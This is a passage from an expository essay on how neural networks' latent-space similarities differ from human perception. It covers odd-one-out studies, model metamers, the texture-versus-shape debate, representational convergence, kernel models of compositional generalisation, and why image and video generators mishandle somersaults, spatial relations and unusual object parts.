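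A network generally places two inputs close together in latent space when treating them alike lowers the loss, regardless of how similar they look to a person. If five-fingered and six-fingered hands both carry the label "hand", separating them does not lower a classifier's loss. Many networks trained without labels follow a similar principle. They learn to give similar vectors to two crops of the same photograph, and often different vectors to crops of different photographs.

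A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|),

where |x| is the length of the vector x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a network represents a picture of a hand with three numbers, for the scene, the skin texture and the layout of the fingers. (Real coordinates seldom have such clear meanings, and some researchers think backpropagation leaves them fractured and entangled.) The target is a normal hand holding a cup, at (3, 3, 1). A six-fingered hand holding a cup is at (3, 3, −1). Both vectors have length √19, so their cosine similarity is (9 + 9 − 1)/19, or 0.89. A person might care far more about the fingers, and we can represent this by multiplying the third coordinate by 5.

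| Picture | Coordinates | Cosine with the target | Cosine with fingers × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-fingered hand holding a cup | (3, 3, −1) | 0.89 | −0.16 |
| Normal hand on a table | (0, 3, 1) | 0.73 | 0.89 |

For the network, the malformed hand is nearer to the target than the normal one. With the person's weighting the order reverses, and it already does so once the multiplier passes about 1.6. These numbers are invented, so they show only that such a mismatch is possible. (Image generators' trouble with somersaults may have a similar cause.)

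The network in this example encoded the extra finger, since the third coordinate has the opposite sign, but gave it little weight. This is a milder fault than losing the information, because a simple rescaling can fix it.

### Which picture is the odd one out?

Psychologists measure similarity by showing people three pictures and asking which one is least like the other two. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, gave networks the same test. They used 1.46 million answers that other researchers had collected from 5,301 people, about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Each network's odd one out was the picture left after pairing the two with the highest cosine similarity.

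Guessing would match the human answer 33.3% of the time. The highest possible score is about 67.2%, because people often disagree with one another. A knife, a table and a candelabra, for example, are harder to judge than a cat, a dog and a candelabra. So people don't share a single perception of similarity that a network could match.

A network's accuracy on ImageNet barely correlated with its agreement with people about similarity (0.099). The number of weights made no difference, and neither did the architecture when the loss stayed the same. The choice of loss and the training data mattered much more.

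Muttenthaler and colleagues then reweighted each network's coordinates, as in the example with the hands. They multiplied every vector by a table of weights W, chosen to best reproduce people's answers, and tested it on objects not used to choose W. Networks trained on very large or varied collections, including photographs with captions, reached 60% to 61.5%, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Results varied little across captioned collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures, so they doubted that even more data would close the gap.

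Some of their other results are much more favourable to the networks. When a model of human judgements predicted that people would answer very consistently, the networks with the broadest training made almost no errors, even without reweighting. For most networks, a linear formula could quite accurately recover the properties that matter most to people, such as whether something is an animal. Less important properties, such as a connection with sport or royalty, were harder to recover.

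However, reweighting to increase agreement with people can make the vectors less useful for other tasks. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports this trade-off in preliminary experiments. A network that must tell dog breeds apart needs distinctions that most people ignore.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, located the mismatch more precisely. They collected new human judgements that compared broadly different things (coarse), compared things within a category (fine), or tested where a category ends. The table gives the percentage of the networks' answers that matched the human majority, before and after they trained the networks to agree with people.

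| Kind of judgement | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Category boundary | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

(A network can score above the last column because it only has to match the majority, while individual people often depart from it.)

An ordinary classifier did worst of the networks on coarse judgements, barely better than guessing. It placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. We would expect this from the formula for z, because training doesn't reward a classifier for putting a lizard nearer to a fish than to a leaf, as long as it labels all three correctly.

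To correct this, they reweighted the vectors of a large network to match the earlier human answers. They used this network to generate similarity judgements for many more pictures, and fine-tuned other networks on those judgements. In the fine-tuned networks' latent space, lizards were near other animals. These networks also performed better on unfamiliar data. With only one labelled example of each class to learn from, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The gain suggests that the mismatch in similarity had been causing some of the errors, which a correlation alone could not have shown.

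They also tested Google's language models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accept pictures as well as text. These did about as well as the better vision networks, or slightly better, but did clearly worse than the fine-tuned networks. Newer models have since replaced both, so the result may not hold for current systems.

### Pictures that only a network can recognise

Odd-one-out tests use ordinary photographs, so they miss images that a network treats as alike but that would never occur as photographs. There must be many such images. If a linear layer turns 784 pixels into 128 numbers, a picture can change in at least 656 independent directions without changing those numbers. People ignore some differences too, so we need to ask whether they ignore the same ones as the network.

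Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for such pictures in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded the vector that a photograph produced at one layer of a network. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the image produced nearly the same vector at that layer. They called the result a model metamer. From that layer onwards, the network processes the metamer and the photograph almost identically, and it gives both the same label.

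People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers usually looked like the original photographs, but those from the last layers often looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than chance. This happened with five standard networks, several of which were among the best available at predicting activity in the brain's visual areas, as well as with five networks trained on larger datasets and with networks trained without labels. Similarly, listeners could make out hardly any words in sounds that two speech-recognition networks still classified correctly.

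One remedy is adversarial training, which deals with a related weakness. An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change the network's answer. To see how this can happen, suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour picture, with every weight either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each number by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score raises it by about 15. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.04. Real networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly close to a given picture.

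Adversarial training uses such altered pictures with their correct labels. Feather and colleagues found that it made the metamers easier for people to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Even so, metamers from late layers remained much harder to recognise than natural pictures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that best resisted adversarial changes did not have reliably more recognisable metamers.

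When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Each network therefore seems to be insensitive to some differences that other networks detect, beyond those that the task requires it to disregard, and this makes its errors harder to foresee.

We can't tell from metamers how often this matters in use. Almost no camera will ever produce a picture that looks like noise but has the same vector as a photograph of a bear. However, an attacker can search for such pictures, and some systems do face attackers.

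### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about how networks differ from people is that networks rely on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. Three other networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

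The training data help to explain why networks rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are far too small to show an animal's shape. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the correct class was among its top five answers 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the full network. Texture is therefore enough to achieve most of the full network's accuracy, so minimizing the loss does little to make a network learn overall shape. When they replaced the textures in the training pictures with the styles of random paintings, ResNet-50's preference for shape rose from 22% to 81%, which shows that the same architecture can learn to use shape.

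However, this training did not make the networks respond to images as people do. Feather and colleagues generated metamers from networks trained on the repainted pictures, and people found them just as hard to recognise as before.

More recent work suggests that the original test exaggerated the preference for texture. The pictures had texture in the background as well as on the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. People in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

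Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. When they smoothed the pictures to reduce texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28%, while a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62% and people kept 76%. This suggests that the standard ResNet-50 depended more on local shape than on texture. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because by their own measures the smoothing left about half of the texture in place.

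Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the scoring gives a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet class for the original pictures, they named the right shape only 4% of the time and the right texture 21%, so they usually named neither. Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 pictures in which people could recognise both shape and texture more reliably. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these pictures, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the original ones.

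On the new test, large networks trained on broad collections favoured shape, including OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned photographs. So the original claim of texture bias probably describes the stronger vision systems poorly. Small systems still show the bias. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard networks favour texture when texture and shape conflict, although its test resembles the disputed one and uses TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Using language to guide training shifted these networks towards shape.

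### Are networks converging on the same similarities?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the boldest reply to the third premise. It compared networks that process pictures with networks that process text, and found that as both kinds get larger, the distances between vectors in one kind become more like those in the other. The two kinds share no inputs, so the similarity would have to come from what the pictures and text describe. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

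If people's concepts also reflect that reality, networks should become more like people as they grow. Agreement between networks does not establish this, because two networks could both place the six-fingered hand next to the normal hand with the cup, while anyone counting fingers would separate them.

Researchers also dispute how similar the networks' representations are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when two sets of vectors are unrelated. Larger networks tend to have longer vectors, which allow more chance resemblances. They also tend to have more layers, and since researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, more layers mean more chances of finding a high score.

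To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's vectors so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption, and recomputed the best match. Repeating this many times shows what scores to expect by chance. They set a threshold that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score as

(score − threshold) / (highest possible score − threshold),

or zero if it fell below the threshold. They did this for 204 pairs of picture and language networks, using 1,024 pictures with text.

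One measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one network with those in another. The correction lowered its correlation with the language network's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure takes the ten nearest neighbours of each item in both networks and counts how many they share. The overlap expected by chance is only about 1% (10/1,023), whatever the length of the vectors. This measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

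Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove the signs of wider convergence, so such convergence may still exist. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, networks with random weights are more similar to each other than trained ones are. Much of the similarity would then come from the shared architecture rather than from learning about the world. The paper also found that trained models were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning fails.

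*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the philosophical conclusion that convergence reveals a single underlying reality. Networks may instead converge on the statistics of their observations, which include accidental correlations. This matters for extrapolation because a shared shortcut would also make networks more alike, until they were tested where the shortcut fails.

Still, agreement about neighbours is fairly consistent with the comparisons with people. Before any fine-tuning, the networks came closest to people in judging where a category ends, which depends mostly on near neighbours, and did worst on relations between distant categories. In a narrower area, *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that networks of various sizes and designs could match human behaviour with geometric shapes well. However, the best-matching layer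 differed widely between networks, and the main analyses used each network's best layer, which makes the match look better than it otherwise would.

### When the features are already right

Even if a network had exactly the coordinates that a person would choose, this would not guarantee compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld found this in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) by analysing kernel models, which predict from similarities to their training examples.

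A small example shows why. The task is to say whether a glove fits a hand, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The input has two perfectly separate features, one for the hand (left or right) and one for the glove (left or right). Let the similarity of two inputs be 1 for each feature they share, plus 1 more if they share both. Identical inputs then have similarity 3, inputs that share one feature have similarity 1, and the others have 0. Three of the four combinations are in the training data:

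- left hand, left glove: +1
- left hand, right glove: −1
- right hand, left glove: −1

Kernel regression gives these examples the coefficients 5/7, −4/7 and −4/7, which reproduce all three answers exactly. The new input, a right hand with a right glove, shares nothing with the first example and one feature with each of the others. The prediction is therefore −4/7 − 4/7 ≈ −1.14, which is strongly negative even though the glove fits.

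For a new combination, the model can only add a value for the hand to a value for the glove. No such sum can capture whether the glove fits, because that depends on the relation between the two. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved a general version of this limit. With more than two parts, the models can still only add values, but these can include values for groups of parts that occurred together in training.

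The model can fail even on an additive task, in which each part contributes a fixed amount to the answer. In an example with the same similarities, the first answer is −2 and the other two are 0, so the fourth should be +2. The model predicts only 0.57 because it attributes part of the training answers to whole combinations instead of to their parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this memorisation leak. It disappears in this example if sharing both features gives no extra similarity.

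Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory assumes that the features stay fixed. A deep network can change its features during training and might learn one for "same side", which would make the glove task easy. But they found that the theory also described the behaviour of several kinds of deep network on tasks like these. So human-like similarity would not be enough to prevent errors on new combinations.

### Unforeseeable or only unfamiliar?

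The glove error would surprise a person who thinks about hands, but anyone who knows how the model adds up its evidence can easily calculate it. Many mismatches in similarity are like this. Once Geirhos and colleagues had measured how ResNet-50 classifies images with conflicting cues, they could expect it to call a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant. People can learn to allow for such differences if they are stable.

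People can also foresee a network's mistakes if its uncertainty is high on the same things that make them hesitate. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this in their later work by comparing each network's uncertainty about the odd one out with the time people took to answer. On coarse judgements, the rank correlation before fine-tuning was between −0.01 and 0.18, so people's hesitation was almost no guide to the network's uncertainty. After fine-tuning on human-like judgements, the correlation was between 0.48 and 0.51. Hesitation is still far from a reliable warning, but the increase shows that training can reduce this part of the problem.

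People cannot easily learn whatever differs from one network to the next, such as metamers specific to a single network or the disagreements among copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. An engineer who retrains a network therefore has to start partly over in learning how it behaves.

The third premise is therefore too strong. Networks group inputs differently from people, but the difference is smaller for networks with broad training, and very small on comparisons where people agree with one another. Some of the resulting errors seem unpredictable only because they are unfamiliar, and measurement can make them predictable. The premise holds for errors that depend on chance details of a particular training run, and for kinds of error that nobody has yet thought to measure.

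## The somersault and other pictures that generators get wrong

Image generators make a mismatch in similarity easy to see, because anyone can count the arms in a picture. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in April 2022, is a good one to examine because its design sends nearly everything through a latent space, and because psychologists and critics tested it heavily.

### How DALL-E 2 made a picture

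DALL-E 2 builds on CLIP, an earlier pair of networks, as Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), explain. One network of the pair turns a caption into a vector, and the other turns a picture into a vector of the same length. CLIP learned from batches of captioned pictures. For each picture i, the training procedure computes the cosine similarity s_ij between the picture's vector and the vector of every caption j in the batch, and converts these similarities into probabilities:

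p_ij = e^(s_ij/τ) / Σₖ e^(s_ik/τ).

The loss is −log p_ii, which falls as picture i becomes more similar to its own caption than to the others. A second term does the same for each caption. The number τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. With τ = 0.01, a difference of 0.05 makes the right caption about 148 times as probable as a rival, and separating the two further barely lowers the loss.

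To make a picture, DALL-E 2 first uses CLIP to turn the caption into a text vector. A network called the prior then generates an image vector z, of the kind that CLIP might produce for a picture fitting the caption. Finally, a decoder draws a picture from z. In symbols,

P(picture | caption) = P(picture | z, caption) · P(z | caption),

which holds because CLIP gives each picture exactly one z. The prior may look like a detour, but it helps. In a test with small versions of the system, Ramesh and colleagues gave the decoder the text vector in place of an image vector. The pictures scored 16.55 on a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, against 7.99 with a prior.

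The prior and the decoder are both diffusion networks. During training, the researchers add random noise to an example and the network learns to remove it. For the prior, the loss is the squared distance between the network's output and the original image vector. To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the caption at each step. The decoder's images are only 64 × 64 pixels. Two more diffusion networks, which don't receive the caption, enlarge them to 256 × 256 and then 1024 × 1024.

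A technique called guidance strengthens the steering. For a share of the training examples, the decoder had to work without the image vector or without the caption, so it can make one prediction with this information and another without it. At each step, guidance uses

prediction without + s · (prediction with − prediction without),

where s is greater than 1, so it exaggerates whatever the information adds. This makes pictures more realistic but less varied. It presumably also favours typical pictures over unusual ones.

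All this took roughly 650 million captioned pictures, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field.

The image vector has 1,024 coordinates. Ramesh and colleagues ranked directions in the latent space by how much pictures vary along them, and found that the leading 319 preserve nearly all the information. They then redrew some pictures using only the leading directions. With few directions, the decoder drew the right kind of scene, such as food with perhaps a container, and with more it drew the particular objects, tomatoes and a bottle. The exact form of things therefore depends on directions along which pictures vary less, and these usually contribute less to the similarity between two vectors.

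### A person doing a somersault

Suppose somebody asks a generator of this kind for a photograph of a person halfway through a somersault. We see the same body as before, turned over, and we know that turning it over doesn't change how many arms it has or where they attach.

Nothing in an ordinary image network guarantees that it will handle upside-down bodies as well as upright ones. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so when a face moves sideways, the response to it moves sideways too but is otherwise unchanged. The network has no similar mechanism for rotation. An upside-down face has its chin where the forehead was, and a unit that responds to upright faces may not respond to it. The network has to learn about upside-down bodies largely from pictures of them, and people are nearly always upright in photographs.

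The loss does little to correct for this. If one in 10,000 pictures of people shows an upside-down body, a given reduction in the error on those pictures lowers the average error on pictures of people by only a ten-thousandth of that amount. Gym floors, clothes and skin appear in many other pictures, so the network gets much more training on them.

Even within a single picture, a misplaced limb adds little to the mean squared error. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a forearm in the wrong place might change 2% of the pixels by 0.5 each, for an error of 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. Making the whole picture brighter by 0.1 gives an error of 0.01, twice as large, although a viewer might not notice the change in brightness and would certainly notice the arm.

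CLIP's training doesn't correct the imbalance either, because captions rarely mention how many arms a person has, and the mat and leotard are usually enough to match a picture to "gymnast on a mat". So a picture with the right gym, clothes and skin but the wrong limbs is probably close to a good one in CLIP's embedding space, like the six-fingered hand holding a cup. An upright gymnast and a correctly drawn upside-down one may be further apart.

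The weak point in this argument is that the decoder computes a picture from all the coordinates of z rather than choosing one by its similarity to the request, so it may use information that hardly affects the similarity. Ramesh and colleagues tested a photograph of an apple with the word "iPod" on a paper label. CLIP gave a probability of 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to the right variety of apple, but when they fed the image vector to the decoder, it still drew apples and never an iPod. So a generator doesn't necessarily confuse two pictures that are close in latent space.

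Pictures of somersaults are also within the support of the training distribution. The internet has plenty of photographs of gymnasts, though far fewer than of people standing or sitting. If generators get somersaults wrong, the cause is sparse data combined with an unhelpful inductive bias. Adding rotated copies of every training picture could supply the missing symmetry, but the generator would then also learn to draw upside-down rooms, unless the rotated pictures were labeled.

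### Gymnasts and dancers on video

The closest thing to a public test of the somersault came from video generators, which extend the same methods to sequences of frames. In July 2024, a clip made with Luma AI's Dream Machine spread widely online. PetaPixel's *Hilarious AI Gymnastics Video Shows How Far the Technology Has to Go* (2024) describes gymnasts who vanish and reappear, often without heads, and whose bodies split into a "starfish of human limbs".

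OpenAI's Sora did no better when it opened to the public that December. On 10 December, the investor Deedy Das posted four floor routines he had generated with it, according to Laughing Squid's *Surreal Videos of Competitive Gymnastics Floor Routines Generated by OpenAI’s Sora*. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Super-Hyped Sora Goes Absolutely Freakshow* describes whirling limbs that change into one another, and the same confusion in clips of a breakdancer and of a gymnast who was supposed to land in a bucket of mustard.

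These clips look a lot like what the somersault argument predicts, with impossible bodies in a fairly ordinary setting. But people shared them because they were funny, and nobody counted the clips that came out well. Fast movement could also explain the errors, because gymnasts move fast as well as turning over, and Al-Sibai notes that Sora often did much better when there was less movement. Testing generators on a slow headstand and an upright sprint would help to separate the two explanations, though I expect both matter.

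Video generators have improved a great deal since then. When OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, it advertised Olympic gymnastics routines among the things earlier generators could hardly do. Companies pick their own demonstrations, though, so these show that good gymnastics clips are possible but not how common they are.

An independent test of AI-generated dance videos gives some idea of the error rate. For *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026), The Markup gave nine requests to each of four commercial generators: Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3. The requests included the Macarena, the chicken dance, a traditional dance from Jalisco in Mexico and a movement from modern dance. Of the 36 clips, 35 showed somebody dancing. Eleven had faults in movement or appearance, including limbs that melted and re-formed and heads that turned separately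 from their bodies. The Markup found that these faults were clearly rarer and milder than in its first tests in late 2024.

None of the 36 clips showed the requested dance, even when the request described the movements step by step. A choreographer who watched one of the clips called it "staggeringly lifelike", so the generators could evidently produce convincing dancing but not a specified dance. Rarity alone doesn't explain this well, since there must be an enormous amount of footage of the Macarena. Perhaps the captions seldom name the dance, or the generators link the name to a style of movement but not to a sequence of steps.

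The test was limited, since each generator had one attempt at each request and a single reviewer judged most of the results. Most of the dances also keep the dancer upright, so the fault rate of 11 in 36 for dancing does not measure how often generators get somersaults wrong. The rate for somersaults may well be higher.

### Copying the closest example

The training data of commercial generators is unknown, so their mistakes can't settle whether they have learned a rule or are imitating similar training examples. To test this, Bingyi Kang and colleagues controlled the training data in their 2024 paper *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. (This is a different group from the Kang and colleagues who found that networks drift towards a constant.) Bingyi Kang's group used a simulator to make videos of simple shapes that move and collide according to the laws of mechanics. They trained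 diffusion models to continue such a video from its first few frames, and measured whether the continuation obeyed those laws.

They tested three regimes. In the first, the objects had new speeds and sizes within the ranges used in training. In the second, the speeds and sizes were outside those ranges. In the third, familiar kinds of object appeared in combinations absent from the training data.

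| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Within the training ranges | Close to perfect with enough data and a large enough model |
| Outside the training ranges | Poor, and more data and larger models did not fix it |
| New combinations of familiar objects | Improved steadily as training covered more combinations |

As the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of visibly abnormal videos among those showing new combinations fell from 67% to 10%. So these models did generalise to new arrangements of familiar things, as long as the training data were varied enough.

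The failures outside the ranges were more revealing. A ball that rolls without friction should keep its speed. When the model was trained only on slow balls and fast balls, with a wide gap between them, and the test ball started at a speed in that gap, the model tended to change the ball's speed to one it had seen in training. In another test, a model trained on red balls and blue squares was given a blue ball and turned it into a blue square.

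Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, speed and shape. This ordering supports the somersault argument, because a generator that preserves colour over shape will get the gymnast's leotard right but the body wrong. The experiment is better evidence for this mechanism than gymnastics clips are. However, the models had no prior training and saw only a few kinds of shape. Commercial generators see far more variety, which helped with new combinations in the experiment.

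Diffusion models can also generate intermediate values of an attribute that were missing from their training data. In *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, also from 2024, Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues trained diffusion models on faces that were either clearly smiling or clearly not smiling. Using a special steering method, they generated faces with a slight smile. They found the same with other attributes and datasets.

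Some slight smiles may have stayed in the training data by mistake. Even if none did, the two results don't contradict each other. The researchers steered the face generator towards a value between the extremes, whereas the model of rolling balls received the intermediate speed in its opening frames and had to maintain it without further guidance. A model may be able to produce an in-between value when steered and still revert to a familiar one without steering. Faces may also be easier, because a slight smile involves the same parts of the picture as a broad one.

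DALL-E 2 handled in-between vectors well too. Ramesh and colleagues gradually rotated one picture's image vector into another's, and the decoder drew natural-looking blends of the two pictures at each stage. Rotating works better than averaging because it keeps the vector's length. The average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.71, which would have been rare in the decoder's training. They also altered pictures using the difference between two text vectors. Moving a lion photograph's vector in the direction from "adult lion" to "lion cub" made the animal younger.

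The pseudonymous writer Gwern describes a stronger case. VGG, a classifier trained on ImageNet, had almost no paintings in its training data, yet programmers can use its internal values to redraw a photograph fairly convincingly in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Gwern says a generator encodes style in its latent space. This is the same manifold account of interpolation, and it is just as hard to test here.

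### A horse on an astronaut

Still pictures show another kind of failure, in which every part looks right but the relations between the parts are wrong. In spring 2022 the best-known picture from an image generator showed an astronaut riding a horse. Gary Marcus's *Horse rides astronaut* discussed the reverse request, for a horse riding an astronaut. Generators of the time tended to put the astronaut on top for either request.

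CLIP might encourage this because its training seldom rewards using word order. If a caption's vector were just the sum of one vector for each word, "a horse riding an astronaut" and "an astronaut riding a horse" would have identical vectors. CLIP's text network does receive the order of the words, but "horse" and "astronaut" are enough to pick the right caption from a batch unless the batch also includes the reversed caption. As with the glove that fits only one hand, adding up the parts would not give the relation between them.

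We can't judge how common the failure is from one request. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) randomly combined 15 basic relations, such as "in", "under", "touching" and "helping", with 12 objects and characters to make 75 short requests. DALL-E 2 generated 18 pictures for each request, and 169 people selected the ones that matched it.

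On average, people accepted 22.2% of DALL-E 2's pictures. The figure was 16.9% for physical relations such as "a box on a knife" and 28.4% for relations that involve somebody acting. "Touching" had the highest rate of any relation, at 42%, but the rate was 87% for a child touching a bowl and 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. DALL-E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup but had trouble with a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman suspect that it succeeded with the child and the spoon because its training data contained many children with bowls and many spoons in cups.

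This fits the idea that generators copy familiar cases, but two requests about touching are slim evidence for it. Iguanas may just be harder to draw next to something. I also wouldn't put much weight on the higher score for actions, because people can be generous about what counts as helping, a possibility Conwell and Ullman raise.

They also used CLIP to score how well each set of pictures matched its request. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with people's judgements. CLIP's similarity score therefore contains some information about whether a relation is right, or at least whether the right objects are there, but not enough to replace a human judge.

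### Was it only DALL-E 2?

Ramesh and colleagues at OpenAI had already noticed a related problem. When they asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, DALL-E 2 struggled more than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator that works from the caption without a CLIP image vector. They suspected that the CLIP vector does not record which property belongs to which object. To check, they turned existing pictures into image vectors and had the decoder redraw them. The redrawn pictures often swapped the colours of two objects. This test used no captions, so the fault could not lie only in how the system processed captions.

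Users ran into the same problem. *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, a 2022 post by the blogger Swimmer963, reports that DALL-E 2 could draw Captain America and Iron Man separately but blended them when asked for both, as if their traits were not tied to either character.

Gwern used this to object to Conwell and Ullman's conclusions. He argued that OpenAI had knowingly given up precision about relations and numbers to get more varied and attractive pictures, so the failures were evidence about that design, not about neural networks in general. Google's Imagen and Parti, which were designed differently, were already much better at counting and at drawing text. In his view, a test of what neural networks can learn about relations should have used those generators.

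OpenAI's own comparison supports the claim that DALL-E 2 trades caption match for variety. People preferred its pictures to GLIDE's for variety 70.5% of the time, but for match with the caption only 45.3% of the time. Conwell and Ullman wrote as though their results applied to image generators in general, but a test of one system cannot support that.

But the failures continued after the design changed. DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, followed requests much better. In a later experiment, 178 people judged whether its pictures matched requests that involved relations, negations and numbers, and none of these reliably got more than 50% agreement. Negations and numbers above three failed most often. So Gwern was right that DALL-E 2 made the problem look worse than it was, but I think he was wrong if he meant that only DALL-E 2 had it.

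### Rabbits with four ears

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has the most useful record of change over time, because he kept the requests the same. He requested pictures of familiar things with unusual parts. He and Marcus first tried these requests in autumn 2022, and Marcus and Davis (2024) recall that DALL-E 2 could "almost never" get such parts right. This is a general judgment rather than a measured rate, and two of the four pictures of a table with a glass top and wooden legs were correct.

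Davis (2024), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, gave 17 of the requests to ChatGPT-4o. If a picture was wrong, he explained the mistake and allowed another attempt, up to three in all. Eleven requests still failed. Davis (2025), in a paper of the same title, repeated the test in July 2025, and only four failed. At least ten of the 13 successes came at the first attempt.

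| Request | November 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit with four ears | Failed | Right first time |
| Violin with strings but no bridge | Failed | Right first time |
| White bicycle with green wheels | Failed | Right first time |
| Violin with flat metal strips for strings | Failed | Right at the third attempt |
| Airplane with an eagle's wings | Failed | Failed |
| Bicycle with no wheels | Failed | Failed |

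In most of the 2024 failures, the generator drew the ordinary object instead of the unusual one requested. The rabbits had two ears, which only grew larger as Davis complained. The violin had a bridge in three nearly identical pictures, although the program that wrote ChatGPT's text reply correctly described strings lying flat against the body.

By July 2025 the mistakes were subtler. The bicycle without wheels had a broken chain, and two corrections didn't fix it. The airplane had an eagle's wings in addition to its own. Davis also asked for a bicycle with both pedals visible. ChatGPT first drew pedals that nobody could have turned, then left one out. These errors concern how a thing works, so a picture with them can look normal to someone who doesn't ride a bicycle.

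Davis used only seventeen requests and chose them because they had caused trouble before, so they can't give an overall error rate. They are better suited to measuring change, and the change in eight months was large.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had expected something like this. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he pointed out that the language model GPT-2 failed many of Marcus's questions, while GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger, did significantly better and failed on different ones. He thought that anyone who concluded from this that no larger network would ever reason well had the trend backwards.

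Alexander also bet a reader in June 2022 that by June 2025 an image generator would get at least three of five complicated scenes right, with ten attempts at each. One scene was a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Another was an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick. He claimed victory after three months based on pictures from Imagen, but had to withdraw the claim when readers disputed the details. He won the bet in 2025, when GPT-4o got all five scenes right.

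To draw these scenes, a model must keep track of which object has which property and where each object goes, an ability DALL-E 2 lacked. Probably nobody has photographed a fox in lipstick with an astronaut, so drawing the scene correctly is compositional generalisation. This is strong evidence against the view that networks trained by gradient descent cannot learn to combine parts in new ways.

It is weaker evidence that size was responsible. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced the diffusion model behind ChatGPT's pictures with one built into GPT-4o, which generates a picture piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. Davis ran one of his two tests before that change and the other after it, although both used a product called ChatGPT-4o. The new generator differed from the old one in size, in design, and probably in training data, so we can't tell from his results or the bet which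 of these made the difference.

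## Whether backpropagation is the cause

Davis tested two picture generators, both of which OpenAI had trained by backpropagation, so the second one's improvement must have come from something else. Poor extrapolation, which critics often blame on backpropagation, could equally be the fault of the objective (the loss that training lowers), the architecture or the data.

### Computing slopes and following them

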